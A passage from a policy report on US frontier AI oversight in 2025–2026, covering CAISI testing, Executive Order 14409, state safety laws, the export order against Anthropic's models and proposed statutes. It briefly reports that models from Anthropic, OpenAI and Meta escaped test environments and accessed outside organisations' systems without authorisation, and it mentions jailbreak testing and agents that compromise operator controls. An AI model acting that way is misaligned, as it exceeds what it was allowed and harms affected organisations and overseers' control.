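The March slides describe the terms CAISI had with frontier developers before the May signings. Developers gave CAISI access to their models before and after release, as in 2024, and also waived their terms of service so that it could try to jailbreak the models and look for security flaws. The two sides shared results confidentially to improve the safeguards and the tests.

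CAISI's access was clearly worth something. For the GLM-5.2 report, it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, a configuration that the public cannot get. This is how readers can learn that Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench while GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. (GLM-5.2's score was slightly higher in the joint report with UK AISI.)

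Those comparisons are most of what CAISI has published about American models. NIST's list of the institute's publications includes no separate evaluation of an American model after the o1 report of December 2024. The public can't tell from CAISI whether it found a serious problem before a particular release, or whether the developer fixed it. There is a reasonable case for keeping an unfixed flaw secret, and companies may cooperate more freely in private, but neither reason justifies withholding basic facts such as which models CAISI tested and when. US AISI published far more than that in 2024, under agreements that were just as voluntary.

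CAISI's budget may also limit how much it can test. Reports put it at either $10 million or $15 million a year. The lower figure matches the ceiling in the 2024 spending law. The higher one may refer to a later year or include other NIST funds, but even $15 million would pay for only about 60 people.

### Executive Order 14409

Mythos Preview and similar models made hacking the administration's main worry about AI in 2026. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the White House briefly considered licensing the most powerful models. Trump cancelled the release of one version of an executive order in May and signed a narrower one on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that the signed order does not require companies to share information about their latest models.

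Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process with these parts:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of AI models' advanced hacking abilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.
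3. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still meet the order's terms. The period also comes before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Section 3 does not set out what happens if the government finds something alarming. It states that it does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", though some critics argue the resulting framework amounts to licensing anyway.

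The order gives NIST a small role. The three lead agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director. The NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models count for the danger that most worried the White House, and its director does not have to consult NIST about the threshold. The order does not mention CAISI. Lutnick had given CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations only, so a classified test was always likely to go to another agency. CAISI could still contribute through its taskforce, which includes the NSA and CISA, and the order does not change its work on biological and chemical risks.

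### A framework nobody outside could read

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later, an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Withholding these details was harder to defend because, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks before.

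The questions in a classified test have to stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. This reason does not apply to the procedure, such as how a company applies, how long the government takes and what it does with the model. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy affected competition, because large companies had read the rules in advance while the White House had largely left out open-source developers.

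The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. It does not appear in NIST's list of the institute's publications, which runs to late November, but NIST did not lead the work, so the omission is only weak evidence that the framework remained unpublished.

### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. He also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, as Open Magazine reported in *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. NIST last edited its general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), the day after the order, and the page still shows its original 2017 date.

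CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks in its mission as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small changes to references to other parts of NIST. We can therefore infer even less about the institute's work from the second renaming than from the first.

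The October guidance on incident readiness, about agents that compromise their operator's controls, was the first document in NIST's list to carry the CAISSI name. It covered a subject close to the old institute's idea of safety, but treated it as a security problem. In 2025 such agents might have seemed too speculative for a body told to focus on demonstrable risks, but by the autumn of 2026 there had been real incidents.

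The November draft on measuring uplift, NIST's Special Publication 2400-801, concerns a weakness in the evaluations. In its biology test of GLM-5.2, CAISI measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A long, confident and wrong answer would count against the safeguards even though it might mislead an attacker. To measure uplift, testers can give similar people the same task, some with the model and some without, and compare how far they get. This takes longer and costs more than running a benchmark, which is difficult on CAISSI's budget when new models arrive every few weeks.

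## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over putting safety duties into law

Ignoring federal guidance on AI carries no fine, but several states have written laws that draw on voluntary standards and impose fines. California passed the first such law aimed at frontier models, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

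### State laws that build on voluntary standards

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and to explain in it how it uses national and international standards and industry best practice. The developer chooses its own limits and doesn't have to adopt the AI RMF or any other particular standard, but it must follow the framework it publishes. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This deals with one weakness of the AI RMF, which a company can claim to use while doing very little.

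SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office can designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict. Developers can then satisfy the state rule by following that law or guidance, so federal guidance could gain legal force in California without action by Congress.

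New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that made it similar to SB 53. Texas took a different approach with HB 149, a general AI law that forbids building or using AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or crime.

| Law | Main duties | Use of voluntary standards | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
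| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a risk framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | The developer explains how it uses them | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Similar | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Texas HB 149 | Avoid the forbidden purposes | Following the Generative AI Profile supports a defence | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | 1 January 2026 |

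The Texas law contains a safe harbour that protects a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The Profile consists of 212 optional suggestions, so it is hard to say what substantial compliance with it would involve. A Texas court may eventually have to decide how many a company must follow.

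Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, offered a similar defence to companies that followed the AI RMF. The legislature postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026, so the defence was not yet available when the White House singled out the law for criticism in December 2025. The Illinois legislature, by contrast, had passed a frontier model safety bill by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

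### The federal order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to stop states from regulating AI separately. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. White House advisers were to draft a bill to preempt state AI laws, or override them with federal law. The order itself could not preempt state laws, so they remained valid unless a court or Congress decided otherwise.

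In March 2026, the White House set out what it wanted from Congress. It said states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their control over where data centres are built, and the right to decide how their own agencies use AI.

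A model trained in one state is available in all the others on the day of its release, and fifty different sets of testing rules would be a nuisance, especially for small developers. These are reasons for a single federal rule. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so if Congress removed the state laws and put no duty in their place, developers would have fewer obligations than they have now.

### The case for voluntary testing

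Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had made a more detailed case for this approach in May, when the White House was considering a government review of models before release.

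Loesel (2026) wrote in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that CAISI could already do what the White House wanted. Developers could agree to share any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, an idea Loesel took from the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier. This would give the government time to find threats and coordinate a response without a new law.

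Another practical advantage of voluntary testing is the quality of access that developers have given CAISI. A regulator could demand the same access, but a company that distrusted the regulator might provide only the legal minimum and contest any further demands in court.

Loesel worried most about abuse of power. A government that can keep a developer from earning revenue can demand concessions. It might begin by asking for safeguards against hacking and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. In Loesel's account, China's rules developed in roughly this way. Beijing required platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended security assessments to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology.

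This is a serious objection to licensing, but it assumes that a government without a licensing law has no comparable power over developers. Five weeks later, the Commerce Department showed that the US government already had such power.

### The June order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order was an export control, a type of rule that normally keeps sensitive technology from other countries. Anthropic said that to comply, it had to disable both models for every customer.

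The government's reasons are known mainly from officials who spoke to Axios, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Officials had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. They appear to have feared that a jailbreak reported by Amazon would give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better defended, which might take a few weeks.

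The administration later lifted the restrictions. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wrote that it did not explain the decision or say what had changed to make the model safe. Sexton also noted that the officials who received the jailbreak report had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The voluntary testing system therefore seems to have played little part in the most forceful federal action yet taken against an AI model.

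OpenAI was more accommodating two weeks later. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of to everyone as planned. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

Adam Conner leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner draws on both episodes to argue that the framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary "in name only", since developers now know what can happen if they refuse a request. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, which makes it hard to separate concern about the model from hostility to its developer. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic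 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to a president deciding alone and in secret.

Nobody outside government can establish how far the pattern extends, because the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. On that date, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. Two cases in one month are good evidence that the government can stop or delay a release, but they don't show that every developer now needs permission.

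Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government acted after release, with no agreed threshold and no formal test. Anthropic itself thought the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but not in this way. On 4 August Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators pressed the administration to explain its standards, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

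### The case for a statute

Third Way proposed mandatory vetting later that month. Sexton first argues that the existing agreements are weak because a developer can leave them at any time and CAISI has too little money to use them systematically. Executive orders are no more secure, since a later president could end Order 14409 as quickly as Trump ended Biden's order.

Sexton's proposal would require an evaluator independent of the developer to judge whether each frontier model is safe to release before it launches, and a model that failed would stay off the market. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Decisions to block a model would have time limits, and the evaluators would publish as much of their reasoning as practicable. Evaluation would continue after release.

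Sexton offers two ways to organise this. CAISI could make the decision. It would have easy access to classified information, but it might be slow and the White House could interfere. Or the government could license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. They might be quicker and better insulated from politics, but the developers would pay them, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Either option would need a stronger CAISI, and Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, has called for the same sum.

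Loesel's objection applies to this plan too, particularly if CAISI has the final say. Sexton replies that the government already has a veto in practice, so the choice is whether to put rules on it. This is a strong reply after June, but a statute would apply the veto to every frontier model, whereas the Commerce Department has used its export powers on only two. The statute would limit abuse only if it also constrained the government, for instance by requiring public reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court. Conner wants both, and suggests that Congress might also be able to override a restriction.

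### Proposals between voluntary guidance and licensing

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, eight days before the order against Anthropic. They argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, that the rules had to survive changes of administration and that the risks cross state lines.

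The draft Great American AI Act would put duties on frontier developers, including audits, and block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the preemption could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also establish CAISI in law, but its standards would remain voluntary, according to a report carried by ArcaMax.

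Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, generally supported the effort but thought the "aggressive auditing regime" put trade secrets at risk. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

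Obernolte and Trahan introduced a second bill in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to Sexton, a private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that neither bill requires anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model.

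Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on the AI Action Plan, has proposed a voluntary system in which private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that met their safety standards. Certified developers would receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would give companies an incentive to join that the AI RMF lacks, but a developer that saw little risk of being sued could still stay out. The public would also lose some of its ability to sue developers that joined.

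OpenAI has proposed a stronger CAISI and federal rules modelled on the state laws. It would probably find such rules easy to accept, since it already has to comply with California's and would gain a single national standard. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was also the company most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

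Senators in those talks were debating a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By late September the main negotiators, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had reached a standstill.

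### The testing incidents

Over the summer and early autumn, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond their test environments and reached outside systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website.

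The companies disclosed these incidents themselves, which supporters of voluntary guidance can cite in its favour, but outsiders cannot know how many others went unreported. Even SB 53 may not have required reports of most of these incidents. It counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, and a model's deception of its developer only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Breaking into another organisation's computers might meet neither condition.

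### The White House accord and Warner's bill

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
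2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The third and fourth layers are more definite than anything in the AI RMF, where outside evaluation is one suggestion among many. But the accord has no penalty or enforcer, and the auditors report to the company's own board. Trump called it "morally binding". When asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

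The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

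Warner proposed such a law the same day. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

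The bill was Warner's second in ten weeks. The first, in July, would have made testing mandatory but left incident reporting voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). It would also have given the NSA access to a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, and fined companies that failed to comply at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The disclosures between the two bills probably help to explain why the second made reporting compulsory.

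Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. That day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But the day's news also included a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

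Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz objected, saying the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily or behind closed doors.

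Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk. His wish to involve judges is also close to Conner's demand for judicial review, although the two come from opposite political camps. Preemption looks harder to agree on, because Warner's supporters would have to give up existing state duties in exchange for federal ones that might be weaker. Compulsory testing also has some Republican support. Senator Josh Hawley called for it in the Washington Post that same day, on national security grounds.

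### After the accord

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force is to put the accord into practice. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

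Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a body of this kind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The authority is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from federal law, which requires most brokerage firms to join and puts its rules under the commission's supervision. An AI body created without a statute could set standards and expel members, but an expelled developer could keep releasing models.

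Congress left Washington at the start of October without passing a frontier safety law. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote on his bill would have to wait for the session after the 3 November elections. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again, as the bills to put the institute into law did two years earlier.
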